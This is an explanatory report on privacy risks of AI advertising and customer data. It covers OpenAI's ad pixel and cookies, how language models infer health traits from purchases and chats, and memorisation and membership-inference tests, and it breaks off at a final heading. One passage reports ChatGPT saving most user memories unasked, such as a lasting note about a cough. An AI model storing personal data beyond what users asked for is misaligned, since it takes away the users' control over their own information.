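Hashed email addresses are not anonymous, though companies often describe them that way. OpenAI's matching, like Meta's, relies on the same address always producing the same hash. The advertiser first removes spaces and converts capitals to lowercase, so that "Dana@Example.com" becomes "dana@example.com", and then hashes the result with a common function called SHA-256. If Dana gave ChatGPT the same address, OpenAI can hash its own copy, get an identical string, and link her account to her entry on the pharmacy's list.

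Hashing doesn't make addresses anonymous, because OpenAI can still match them, and custom audiences depend on that matching. A company could prevent outsiders from matching its hashes by adding a secret value to each address before hashing it, but then OpenAI couldn't match them either.

A hash is difficult to reverse directly, but anyone can guess an input and check whether its hash matches. Someone with a stolen file of hashed addresses and a marketing database of real ones can hash the whole database and look for matches. Phone numbers are even easier to recover. US numbers have ten digits, so there are at most ten billion of them, and a single modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds.

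Hashing still has some value, because OpenAI doesn't directly receive the addresses of customers who have never used ChatGPT. But whether or not the file is hashed, the pharmacy should treat it as personal data and enter "email address" in the map's identifier column.

### How purchases get back to OpenAI

When someone clicks an ad in ChatGPT, OpenAI adds a code to the web address of the page they land on. The shop's measurement pixel saves the code in a cookie, a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser. If the person then buys something, the pixel reports the purchase along with the code, and OpenAI credits the sale to the ad. This cookie lasts 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Measurement Pixel*. Another cookie holds a random reference to the browser for 365 days.

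If the code is missing, OpenAI can use contact details instead. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes automatic matching, in which the pixel finds customer information in the shop's web forms, hashes it and sends it with the purchase data. OpenAI made this the default for new pixels and scheduled it to be turned on for existing ones on 17 August 2026, unless the advertiser opted out. A shop that installed the pixel in June may therefore now be sending more data than it originally agreed to.

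OpenAI can also count a purchase by someone who saw an ad within the past day but never clicked on it. Without a click there is no click code, so OpenAI needs another way to connect the shop's customer with the person who saw the ad, such as contact details. Shops can also report purchases directly from their own servers, and blocking cookies or tracking scripts does not stop these reports.

The list of customer data that OpenAI accepts from advertisers has grown quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI told shops in *JavaScript Pixel* not to send phone numbers, even hashed ones. By November, it accepted hashed phone numbers and first and last names. It also accepts city, region and postal code without hashing. OpenAI's current *US privacy policy* mentions receiving purchase data from advertisers. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* reports that earlier versions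 did not.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI does with this data. Its pixel documentation states that it doesn't currently use pixel data to personalise ads for individual users. Yet the European policy lists showing "more relevant ads" among the uses of data from advertisers, and OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* makes a similar point about measurement. These statements can be consistent, because OpenAI could learn from thousands of purchases that people planning walking holidays often buy seamless socks, and show more sock ads in such chats, without using Dana's own purchase to choose her ads. But "currently" leaves room for a change. Shops can opt each purchase out of future personalisation, but purchases are included by default.

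### The September cookie investigation

In September 2026, the security researcher Buchodi found another possible link between shops and ChatGPT accounts, a cookie called "__obi" (Buchodi, 2026, *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*). While someone is using ChatGPT, their browser creates a random identifier, and OpenAI's server returns a signed token containing the identifier and a code for the account. The browser passes the token to OpenAI's advertising server, which stores the identifier as a cookie for a year. When the person later visits a shop with OpenAI's pixel, the browser sends the cookie back to OpenAI with data about the page.

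Buchodi reproduced this on an Android phone and compared the results with several months of traffic from 936 advertisers' pixels. In the phone test, OpenAI received the same cookie value from 12 commercial websites, including Wayfair, Eventbrite and HelloFresh. In the advertisers' traffic, 12 of 30 cookie values appeared under more than one advertiser.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI issues a token containing both an account code and the cookie's value | Observed |
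| Chrome on Android sends the cookie to OpenAI from advertisers' sites | Observed |
| A similar token exists for signed-out users | Observed; its code for the device lasted at least 27 days |
| OpenAI joins shop visits to ChatGPT accounts on its servers | Not observed |
| OpenAI uses those visits to personalise the visitor's ads | Not observed; OpenAI denies doing so at present |
| Chrome on a desktop computer does the same | Not tested |
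| iPhone browsers do the same | No, because Apple's browser engine blocks such cookies |

The investigation's title therefore claims more than its evidence supports. As Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) also notes, nobody observed the final match on OpenAI's servers. But the token shows that OpenAI has the information to make it, and it is hard to see why the company would include an account code it never meant to use. The link also doesn't exist for everyone, since only about one ChatGPT session in five produced a token, and ChatGPT's mobile website showed ads without creating one.

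Buchodi also found that OpenAI lists the cookie under analytics, not marketing, so someone who accepts analytics cookies but refuses marketing cookies can still get it. When he asked why, OpenAI's support team said it would share his observations internally but did not answer the question.

The pixel collected contact details more widely than OpenAI's help page suggests. Besides web forms, it read text on the page and the data that shops pass to other marketing tools. Data that the pixel collected automatically appeared in 685 events, and data that shops deliberately supplied appeared in 255. Automatic matching was on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting Buchodi could determine, including those of every lender in the traffic.

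A shop's consent banner may not stop the cookie either. If a shop needs consent, OpenAI tells it to set the pixel to "no consent" until the visitor agrees, which blocks reports of purchases and other events. But Schipper (2026) explains in *You installed OpenAI's tracker yourself* that the browser sends the cookie when it requests the pixel's script, before the pixel's code can run. Shops can prevent this by loading the script only after the visitor agrees.

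### What a page address can reveal about health

The pixel can send health information even if no form collects it. In a 2026 test of US telehealth sites, Zoltan's organisation, PrivacyAffairs, found that the pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. Some page addresses in Buchodi's traffic named a medical condition, a debt-solutions service and an intake form for a lawsuit.

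According to OpenAI's documentation, the pixel automatically adds the page's "origin", which normally means little more than the domain name. Buchodi saw it send the path too, but never the search terms that sometimes follow. The pixel is also set not to read certain form fields, such as diagnosis and medical history, but this doesn't stop it from sending a page address that names a disease.

According to iTnews' *OAIC sweep unearths health sites' covert user tracking*, Australia's privacy regulator found that a TikTok pixel on the health site Medmate had sent full URLs that named conditions and medications. Medmate's banner mentioned cookies but didn't name TikTok or explain that the site sent data to outside servers.

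On the pharmacy's site, an address ending in "/diabetes/foot-care" would alone reveal a visitor's likely interest in diabetes. If the chain wants to measure ChatGPT ads, it should keep the pixel off pages about health conditions, turn off automatic matching, and load the script only after consent. It should then inspect what a test browser sends, because the observed traffic differs from the documentation.

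### Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Zoltan checked other companies' help and news pages on 6 December 2026 and found different arrangements:

| Service | Where the ads appear | What can influence them | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | On Facebook and Instagram, not in the chat | Typed and spoken chats, except on topics Meta lists as sensitive | None |
| Microsoft Copilot | In the chat, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat; with personalisation, also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data | "Allow ads personalization" |
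| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | In Google Search, and inside AI answers in 12 countries | The search; with personalisation, also the user's Google ad profile | "Personalized ads" in My Ad Center |
| Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Alexa+ | In shopping chats and Alexa+ conversations | Activity on Amazon | Advertising Preferences and Alexa Privacy settings |

Meta's use of AI chats to target ads is the easiest to miss, because no ad appears in the chat. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking could see an ad for boots on Instagram the next day. Meta announced the change in October 2025, and Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025) gives 16 December as the start date. The change doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, Zoltan found no way to turn it off, though people can keep their WhatsApp chats with Meta AI separate by leaving WhatsApp out of Accounts Center,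 which links a person's Meta accounts. In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission, the privacy group EPIC (2025) argued that the practice had serious consequences for users, especially young people, and asked the regulator to use its existing powers over Meta.

Turning off personalisation in Copilot or ChatGPT limits the data used for ads but does not remove the ads. Ads in Google's AI answers resemble ordinary search advertising, while Amazon can draw on a shopping history that most chat companies don't have. "Chat" data can mean only the current conversation on one service and years of saved conversations on another. An advertiser's data map therefore needs separate rows for each platform.

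### Exclusions, and which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. It also bars political ads, and any ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. To identify minors, it uses the age on the account and, where available, a prediction based on signals such as when someone uses ChatGPT and which topics they discuss. Predicting age this way means analysing adults' use of ChatGPT as well as children's.

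The health rule covers where ads appear. If Dana asks ChatGPT about metformin, she shouldn't see an ad below the answer. It is less clear whether that chat could influence an ad the next week, when she asks about walking shoes. OpenAI says in its US policy that it doesn't process sensitive data to infer people's characteristics. That should rule out the worst cases, but a system might still infer an interest in comfortable shoes from a conversation about numb feet.

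Outsiders can check anything that happens on their own screen or device. They can open a new account and look at its default settings, ask hundreds of health questions and count the ads, or record what a browser sends, as Buchodi did. Journalists can also buy ads, as 404 Media did, to see which lists OpenAI accepts.

Outsiders can only partly test some promises. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and Zoltan advises readers to treat this as a promise because nobody outside the company can verify it. Researchers could compare thousands of answers from accounts with and without ads. A large difference would be strong evidence of a problem, but finding none wouldn't rule out a small or occasional influence. Researchers could also test whether browsing affects ads by setting up two identical accounts, visiting online shoe shops from only one, and comparing the ads each account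 gets.

Only an auditor or regulator with access to OpenAI's systems could confirm that it deletes customer lists within 24 hours, removes ads data within 30 days, or does not link shop visits to accounts. The pharmacy can still rely on those statements in its map if it labels them as OpenAI's account of its own practices.

### Assistants without ads

Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. Perplexity, an AI search company, phased out its ads in late 2025, though Zoltan doesn't report a similar pledge. Google's Gemini app has no ads yet and by default doesn't use chats for advertising, but a job advert reported on 1 December was for someone to introduce them. The owners of Grok told advertisers in August 2025 that paid placement was coming, but Zoltan found no sign of a launch.

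An assistant without ads can still send data to advertising and analytics companies. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, in which six of nine chatbots sent outside trackers the titles of chats or links to them. A title such as "Metformin side effects" can reveal a conversation's subject even if the tracker never receives the text. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. Pages that users had shared from Grok also sent TikTok a screenshot.

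## Measuring what a model can infer from purchases, searches and chats

A data map shows who receives a customer's records, but not what the recipients could work out from them. A model might guess, for instance, that the customer has diabetes. An inference audit measures how often such guesses are right. The auditor gives a model the records of people who have already disclosed a trait, asks it to predict that trait, and compares its predictions with what they disclosed.

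### How to run an inference audit

The pharmacy chain could audit its planned emails in six steps.

1. Choose the attributes. The chain should start with traits that could hurt a member if a supplier, employer or housemate learned them, such as diabetes, pregnancy or HIV, even if nobody plans to use them. It should also include one trait that purchases can't reveal, such as being born on an even-numbered day. If the model seems to predict that, the test has a fault.
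2. Obtain the true answers with consent. The chain can survey a sample of members, explain why it is asking, let them skip any question, and keep their answers out of the marketing database. It should ask about the member and the rest of the household separately.
3. Fix the model's input. The model should receive exactly what the live system would give it, and the auditor should record the model version, the prompt and the number of purchases. The chain could test segment labels alone, then baskets, then baskets with searches.
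4. Pick a baseline. If 10% of members have diabetes, a program that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. A better baseline uses only the year of birth, because type 2 diabetes becomes more common with age. Any improvement on that baseline comes from the purchases.
5. Score the predictions. The auditor needs an overall score, the number of right and wrong guesses at the cut-off the company would use, and separate results for women, men and each age group.
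6. Repeat with less data. The auditor can remove the searches, cut the history from 90 days to 30, or drop products such as glucose test strips that almost state the answer. If a shorter history sells as much and reveals less, the chain has no reason to keep the longer one.

The true answers are usually the hardest part to get. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get them: calculating them from the records, using answers that someone has already recorded, and, where no objective answer exists, asking several leading models and treating their replies as the reference. Asking other models may be reasonable for a question like "How much does this customer know about electronics?" It is a poor way to check a health prediction, because the models may share the same mistaken assumptions about who buys a product such as seamless socks.

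### What AUC measures

Models often give each person a score, and the company treats people who score above a chosen cut-off as having the trait. AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate people with the trait from people without it across all possible cut-offs. The curve plots the share of people with the trait whom the model correctly flags against the share of other people whom it wrongly flags.

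There is an easier way to understand the number. Pick one member with diabetes and one without, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the member with diabetes the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score with diabetes > score without) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.6, the model ranks a member with diabetes above a member without it in about 60 of every 100 such pairs. If the pharmacy surveyed 2,000 members and 200 of them had diabetes, a measured AUC of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.04.

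AUC doesn't depend on how common a trait is. This makes it useful for comparing models, but it can't show how many of the people a company flags actually have the trait.

### What simple models inferred from Amazon purchases

The most detailed public test of purchase data used shopping histories donated by US Amazon customers, who also answered a survey. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 of these customers, each of whom had bought at least 50 different products.

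For each trait, these researchers trained a support vector machine rather than a language model. A support vector machine is a standard type of classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate people who have a trait from people who don't. The only input was which of 1,619 product categories each customer had ever bought from, without prices, dates or quantities. The researchers trained each classifier on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest.

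Gender was the easiest trait to predict, with an AUC of 0.912 for women and 0.893 for men. The AUC was 0.868 for people aged 55 and over and between 0.76 and 0.81 for the three racial groups in the study. It was lower for most health and lifestyle traits: 0.728 for smoking cigarettes, 0.634 for marijuana and 0.631 for alcohol.

Across all customers, the AUC for diabetes was 0.612. The survey asked whether the customer, anyone in their household or anyone sharing their Amazon account had diabetes, so a "yes" might refer to someone whose shopping wasn't in the history. The paper's summary gives an AUC above 0.8, but that figure (0.819) applies only to the small group of people who lived alone and shared their account with nobody.

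The researchers' explanation that household answers had blurred the signal is plausible, since the AUC for gender also rose in this group, to about 0.96. But only 61 of the 898 people in the group reported diabetes, and the researchers scored the model only on people in the test set, which probably included about a dozen of the 61. The true AUC for diabetes could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0.67 to 0.97. The AUC for marijuana use fell in the same group, to 0.589. The safer estimate for a shop whose customers often buy for their families is 0.612.

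### How much data a prediction needs

Berke and colleagues also hid some of the product categories from their models, to see how accuracy grows with data. The AUC for gender was above 0.6 with a random 1% of categories and above 0.8 with 15%, after which more data helped less. The AUC for diabetes rose slowly, from 0.517 with 1% of categories to 0.574 with half and 0.612 with all of them. It was still rising as the last categories were added, so a company with data on more kinds of purchases could probably do better.

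The researchers then added categories in roughly the order Amazon expanded into them. Books alone gave an AUC of 0.656 for identifying men. Adding shoes raised it to 0.766, products from the grocery chain Whole Foods to 0.798, and everything else to 0.893. For diabetes, books and shoes together did no better than chance, at 0.498. A shop that merges with another or buys its data may therefore be able to infer things that neither could infer alone.

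To find the most revealing products, the researchers used a simpler model that gives each category an odds ratio, the factor by which buying from it multiplies the odds of having a trait. Containers for disposing of needles had an odds ratio of 7.45 for diabetes. If a customer otherwise had a 10% chance of having diabetes, buying one would raise the estimate to about 45%. Rolling papers had an odds ratio of 34 for marijuana use, and ashtrays had one of 18 for cigarette use. Less obviously, pickles and trampolines predicted that a customer was White.

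Some of these links are probably coincidences. The three best predictors of diabetes were shower caps, needle containers and animal muzzles, in that order. With 516 "yes" answers and more than 1,600 categories, a few products will look revealing by chance. Before removing a product from its data, the pharmacy should check that the link also appears in a second group of customers.

Removing products from a purchase history hides some traits better than others. Much of the information about smoking comes from a few products, so removing ashtrays and cigarette cases could help. Predictions of gender and race rely on many weak clues, and the models could still predict gender fairly well without 85% of the product categories.

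### Language models on the same shopping data

Two later studies gave purchases from the same Amazon collection to language models. In *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, estimate the probability of ten traits from the product names in each person's history. They didn't train it on any of the survey answers. The results for 3,781 people appear below beside those of Berke and colleagues.

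| Trait | AUC: classifier trained on survey answers | AUC: language model without that training |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| Cigarettes | 0.728 | 0.523 |
| Marijuana | 0.634 | 0.598 |
| Alcohol | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| Recent pregnancy | Not tested | 0.816 |
| Recently had a child | Not tested | 0.791 |
| Wheelchair use | Not tested | 0.715 |
| Recently lost a job | Not tested | 0.501 |

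The columns are only roughly comparable because Mitsuhashi and colleagues left out anyone who had none of the ten traits, counted people who had recently stopped smoking as smokers, and didn't run an older type of classifier on the same people. But the language model was no better than the classifier at detecting diabetes and apparently much worse at detecting smoking, even though it was given full product names and the classifier was given only categories. A stronger model might match the classifier.

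The model did well where a few products point clearly to one event, such as pregnancy, since few people buy prenatal vitamins for any other reason. It couldn't detect job loss at all. Its average AUC across the ten traits was only 0.611, but for a pharmacy, the AUC of 0.816 for pregnancy matters more.

People don't always have the trait their purchases suggest. When the researchers asked the model to interpret a purchase from a baby registry, it inferred that the buyer had recently celebrated the birth of a friend's or relative's child. A cruder system might have assumed the buyer was a new parent and sent them nappy coupons.

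Breckenridge and colleagues got weaker results when they asked smaller models to guess a household's income from 10 to 50 Amazon purchases. The best model, choosing among six income brackets, was off by an average of 1.27 brackets with 10 purchases and 1.71 with 50. Showing it more purchases had no consistent effect. If customers were spread evenly across the brackets, always guessing the third would be off by an average of 1.5. The researchers didn't report such a baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the model inferred anything from the purchases.

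These two studies test language models directly on general online shopping, but neither compares a language model with a trained classifier on the same people. No published test appears to cover a pharmacy's baskets combined with its customers' searches, which is the input in Dana's prompt. Pharmacy baskets could be more revealing than Amazon histories because more of the products concern health, or less revealing because people often collect things for relatives. The chain would have to run its own audit to find out.

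### From online posts to chat histories

Research on what language models can infer about people began mostly with public posts. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gave models comments from real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer traits such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct answer up to 95% of the time. Using the model cost about 100 times less than using human investigators and was 240 times faster.

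The answers counted as correct in that study came from people who read and labelled the profiles, not from the Reddit users themselves. The 85% therefore covers traits that a careful human reader could also find in the text, and doesn't mean a model can correctly guess 85% of everyone's traits.

Later systems have reached similar accuracy. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% accuracy on a set of invented posts covering eight traits and 84.6% on another collection. The system also cites the posts behind more than 98% of its predictions. An auditor could use the same approach to find the few purchases or searches that reveal a trait, and delete those instead of the whole history.

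Private chats were harder to study, because few people had supplied both their conversations and the personal details needed to check a model's guesses. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories and complete a survey. The researchers removed messages in which people directly stated details such as their age, gender or religion. They then asked Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, to infer each person's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

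The scores below are F1 scores, averaged across groups and weighted by the size of each group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most people in a group and rarely puts others in it.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

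The language model did far better than the trained classifier on country, though part of this was easy because the language someone writes in, such as Portuguese, narrows down where they are likely to be from. On age it barely beat the classifier. When it identified someone's gender or country correctly and consistently, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. Deleting old chats may therefore do little to hide these traits.

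The average scores also concealed large differences between groups. The model correctly identified 89% of men but only half of women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its written explanations showed that these errors arose because it tended to take technical questions as a sign of being male, fluent English as a sign of being American, and modern interests as a sign of being young. An ad system that relied on these guesses would expose people who fit the stereotypes and wrongly describe everyone else.

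### Searches compared with chats

Zaman and Garimella also collected Google and YouTube histories from 212 of the Indian participants. This allowed them to compare what the same model could infer about the same people from different sources:

| Trait (weighted F1) | ChatGPT messages | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
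| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The best source depended on the trait. Chats revealed more about age, education and voting, perhaps because people explain their circumstances in them, while searches revealed more about religion and income. The gender scores are less impressive than they look because 174 of the 212 people were men, so a program that always guessed "male" would have scored about 0.74.

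The study didn't test whether a model could infer an illness from chats, but a model often wouldn't need to, because people mention their health directly. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 conversations from the same donors and found health information in about 21%. Their broad definition included people giving their age or job while asking a health question. They classed about 3.6% of all conversations as posing a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they named a hospital or a stigmatised condition.

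Zaman and Hoque also looked at 7,051 memories that ChatGPT had saved. Users had explicitly asked for fewer than 5% of them. ChatGPT had saved the rest without being asked, and sometimes turned a passing complaint into a lasting description, such as a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The note stays until someone deletes it, even if the cough clears up in a week. ChatGPT's personalised ads can draw on memories, so an audit of chat data should cover saved notes as well as conversations.

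Customers can't easily protect themselves by watching what they write. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which traits a language model could infer from them. The participants did slightly better than chance. When they tried to rewrite the texts to hide a trait, they succeeded 28% of the time. Most of them used chatbots at least several times a week, so inexperience probably wasn't the main reason they did poorly. Someone who agrees to share their "purchase history" may have little idea what a model can infer from it.

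### Why most flagged customers may not have the trait

Suppose the pharmacy has 200,000 members, 10% of whom have diabetes, and uses a model to identify them. The model correctly identifies 70% of the members with diabetes and wrongly flags 20% of those without it.

- 20,000 members have diabetes, and the model flags 14,000 of them.
- 180,000 members don't have diabetes, and the model wrongly flags 36,000 of them.
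- The model flags 50,000 people in total, and 14,000 of them, or 28%, have diabetes.

Most flags are wrong because most members don't have diabetes. The model wrongly flags 20% of the 180,000 members without diabetes, which is more people than the 70% it correctly flags among the 20,000 who have it. The share of wrong flags rises as the condition gets rarer. If only 1% of members had it, the same model would flag 41,000 people, and about 3% of them would have the condition.

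A list that is wrong about 72% of the people on it can still make money. Diabetes is 2.8 times as common on the list as among members in general, so a company selling diabetic socks would waste fewer ads by using it. Sales figures therefore give the chain no reason to correct the mistakes.

The 14,000 people the model flagged correctly now have a health condition on file that they may never have mentioned to the pharmacy. Some may have hidden it from an employer or a partner. A data breach, a careless email or a shared customer list could reveal the condition, and they couldn't make it private again. The sections on law cover whether inferred health data is protected.

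The label is false for the other 36,000 members. They may get emails that worry or embarrass them, and another company that obtains the label might treat them as ill. They can't correct the label if they don't know it exists. Some of them buy for a relative with diabetes, so the label reveals something true about that relative, who may never have joined the loyalty scheme.

The chain could raise the score at which it flags people. The table shows the effect, assuming that the scores of people with and without diabetes follow two bell curves of equal width.

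| Cut-off (illustrative) | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | People with diabetes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, clears 80% | 14,000 | 36,000 | 28% | 6,000 |
| Catches 39%, clears 95% | 7,800 | 9,000 | 46% | 12,200 |
| Catches 17%, clears 99% | 3,400 | 1,800 | 65% | 16,600 |

A stricter cut-off mislabels far fewer people and exposes fewer people who have diabetes. But an employee who sees a label from the strictest list can assume it is probably true, which makes the list more harmful to the 3,400 people it describes correctly. The chain can avoid both mislabelling people and exposing their diabetes only by not making the prediction.

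The example also assumes a more accurate model than either study found across larger groups. Catching 70% of people with diabetes and clearing 80% of those without it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83, close to the result for Amazon customers who lived alone. Across larger groups, both studies found an AUC of about 0.60. At that level, a model that cleared 80% of people without diabetes would catch only about 31% of those with it. It would expose fewer people with diabetes, but about 85% of the 42,200 people it flagged would not have the condition.

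### Could companies always do this?

Retailers and data brokers were predicting customers' traits long before language models existed. Berke and colleagues cite a 2013 study of 58,000 Facebook users in which a model used people's "likes" to predict gender with an AUC of 0.93 and cigarette use with an AUC of 0.73. Their own classifiers also use an old technique. The evidence from Amazon purchases doesn't clearly show that language models have made these predictions more accurate, so a large company with good data and analysts may have gained little accuracy from them.

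The cost and the skill required have changed more, because a language model doesn't need a labelled dataset for each trait. Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that reading one customer's history with a cheap commercial model costs between 0.1 and 1 US cent, so profiling all 200,000 of the pharmacy's members would cost $200 to $2,000. An employee with no training in statistics could write the prompt.

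The clearest evidence on scale comes from a large Japanese bank that uses Mitsuhashi and colleagues' system for marketing. Staff used to read individual customers' transactions and write short descriptions by hand. They could do this for only a handful of audiences and didn't try to identify life events from signs such as a recent payment to a wedding venue or maternity clinic. The system now profiles tens of millions of customers, and marketers can search for people who fit almost any description.

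The bank has the model interpret about 50,000 common payment patterns, and ordinary software attaches each interpretation to every customer with that pattern. This costs about 1/300 as much as asking the model about each customer. When the researchers tested the approach on the Amazon data, the average AUC was 0.611, the same as when the model read each person's full history.

The pharmacy's plan to keep members' records out of prompts would not prevent this technique. The chain could ask a model what it means when someone buys both urea foot cream and seamless socks, receive the answer "probably has diabetes", and add that health label to every member who bought both, including Dana. An inference audit should therefore include any labels that a model attaches to products or segments.

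The bank's system also shows that a company can limit what it infers. It runs on the bank's own computers, and the researchers left sexual orientation out of the traits it predicts. But the people who built it chose to do these things, and another company could add sexual orientation by changing a few words in the prompt.

### Why privacy tests often miss inference

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% concerned either memorisation of training data or protecting chats from direct exposure, for example by encrypting them. Fewer than 8% covered inferring traits, leaks through AI agents or gathering scattered facts about a person.

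These numbers measure researchers' attention, not how much harm each problem causes. They also leave out some relevant work. Berke and colleagues point out that earlier studies of purchases mostly aimed to give businesses more information about their customers. A paper on guessing shoppers' ages from their baskets might therefore appear at a data-mining conference without counting as privacy research.

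The imbalance still affects anyone who buys an AI system. A model that has never seen Dana's data can pass all the established tests for memorisation, but it could still infer her diabetes the first time someone pastes her basket into a prompt. The pharmacy should ask its supplier for both memorisation and inference tests. For the inference test, it will probably have to provide the customers, the survey and the list of traits itself.

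*When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that the ads a person receives can also reveal their traits. Someone who sees those ads may therefore be able to infer the traits without access to the person's purchase records.

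## Testing for leaks through the model, the ad and the click

Customer data can reach the wrong person even if nobody breaks into a database, and each kind of leak needs its own test. A model may repeat one member's record in another member's email, an ad may reveal something about its recipient to anyone else who sees it, and a click may reveal to the advertiser which audience a visitor belongs to.

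The pharmacy's segment emails keep members' records out of the model. But the marketing team might later want to fine-tune a model on two years of baskets, searches and past emails, so that it learns the chain's style and which offers sell.

### Records that a fine-tuned model memorises

Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training text. Thousands of members buy vitamin D in winter, so the model can predict those purchases from a general pattern without memorising anyone's record. A note such as "Dana R. returned the urea cream because it made her left heel bleed" follows no pattern, so the model can only predict it well by memorising it. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and a weekly mailing could put about 100 near-identical copies of Dana's details into a two-year training file.

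Someone who knows how such a note begins may be able to get the model to complete it. Du and colleagues describe several ways to measure this. The strictest counts only word-for-word copies, so it would miss an email in which "seamless socks" became "socks without seams". Looser measures count text that is close in wording or meaning. Newer ones estimate the probability that the model will reproduce a passage, since its output can vary between attempts.

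Even a rare leak matters to a company that sends a lot of email. Suppose one email in 100,000 contained another member's details (an illustrative figure). The chain would send two of these a week, or about 100 a year. An employee who read 1,000 sample emails would still have a 99% chance of finding none.

### Planting fake records

A more sensitive test uses fake records, often called canaries. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to score them in *The Secret Sharer*, a study of memorisation in neural networks. The pharmacy's tester could invent a member called Orla Quince, give her a random four-digit locker code, such as 7306, and add her record to the training data. After fine-tuning, the tester calculates the probability the model gives to "Orla Quince's locker code is 7306" and to the same sentence with each of the other 9,999 possible codes. The tester then sorts the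 codes from most to least probable to find the planted code's rank.

Exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

If the model retained nothing, the planted code could rank anywhere in the list, and its exposure would usually be low. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses that someone using the model would need to find the code. The maximum exposure here is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3.

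| Copies in the training data (illustrative) | Rank of the planted code | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4,870 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 39 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 13.3 |

A rank of 1,250 or better would happen by luck one time in eight, so the tester needs many fake members before drawing conclusions from a score of 3. A rank of 39 or better would happen by luck about one time in 256. The code with 20 copies ranked first out of 10,000, so anyone who asked for the most probable completion would get it. Given these results, the chain should remove duplicates, limit how often each member appears, and repeat the test.

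Some providers don't reveal the probabilities that the formula uses. The tester can instead give the model the start of each fake record, let it continue the text many times, and count how often the right code appears. This method is less sensitive, because a model can rank a code tenth out of 10,000 without ever writing it.

A low score doesn't prove that real customers are safe. The model may retain Orla's record more or less easily than Dana's, so the fake records should resemble real ones in length, style and repetition. A few should contain odd complaints. Du and colleagues report that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, leaks less than full fine-tuning. They also warn that such protections may fail against stronger attacks, so the chain should test its own model whichever method it uses.

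### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record that could be Dana's, perhaps from a receipt, tests whether the company trained on it. The model doesn't have to repeat anything. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the attacker compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the original model assign to the record. A much higher probability from the fine-tuned model suggests that the record was in the training data.

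A recommender that uses a language model can also leak membership through the example customers that developers often put in the prompt to show the model what a good recommendation looks like. An attacker who knows some of Dana's purchases could enter a similar basket and check whether the recommendations are unusually close to the other things she bought. Du and colleagues explain that attacks on examples in a prompt are highly effective because there are only a few of them and each one strongly affects the output. The pharmacy can avoid this problem by inventing its example customers.

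Attacks on the general training data of large models have been much weaker. Early attacks seemed to succeed, but Du and colleagues explain that many studies had compared older text used in training with newer text that wasn't, so the attacks could exploit differences between the two periods. Under fairer conditions, they did no better than guessing. The pharmacy could make the same mistake if it compared members whose spring baskets it used for training with members whose summer baskets it left out. A method that only detected summer purchases, such as sun lotion, would then seem to detect whose data was used in training.

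To avoid this, the chain should leave a random group of members out of fine-tuning and compare them with members it included. It can calculate an AUC, as in the inference audit, where 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance at separating the groups. It should also combine the scores for all of each member's records, since Du and colleagues report that weak signals from single sentences can become reliable when attackers add them up over a whole document. Dana's hundred weekly records could add up in the same way. The chain should check the members with the highest scores separately, because an average can look safe while a few people with unusual baskets are easy to identify.

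### Retrieving the wrong customer's record

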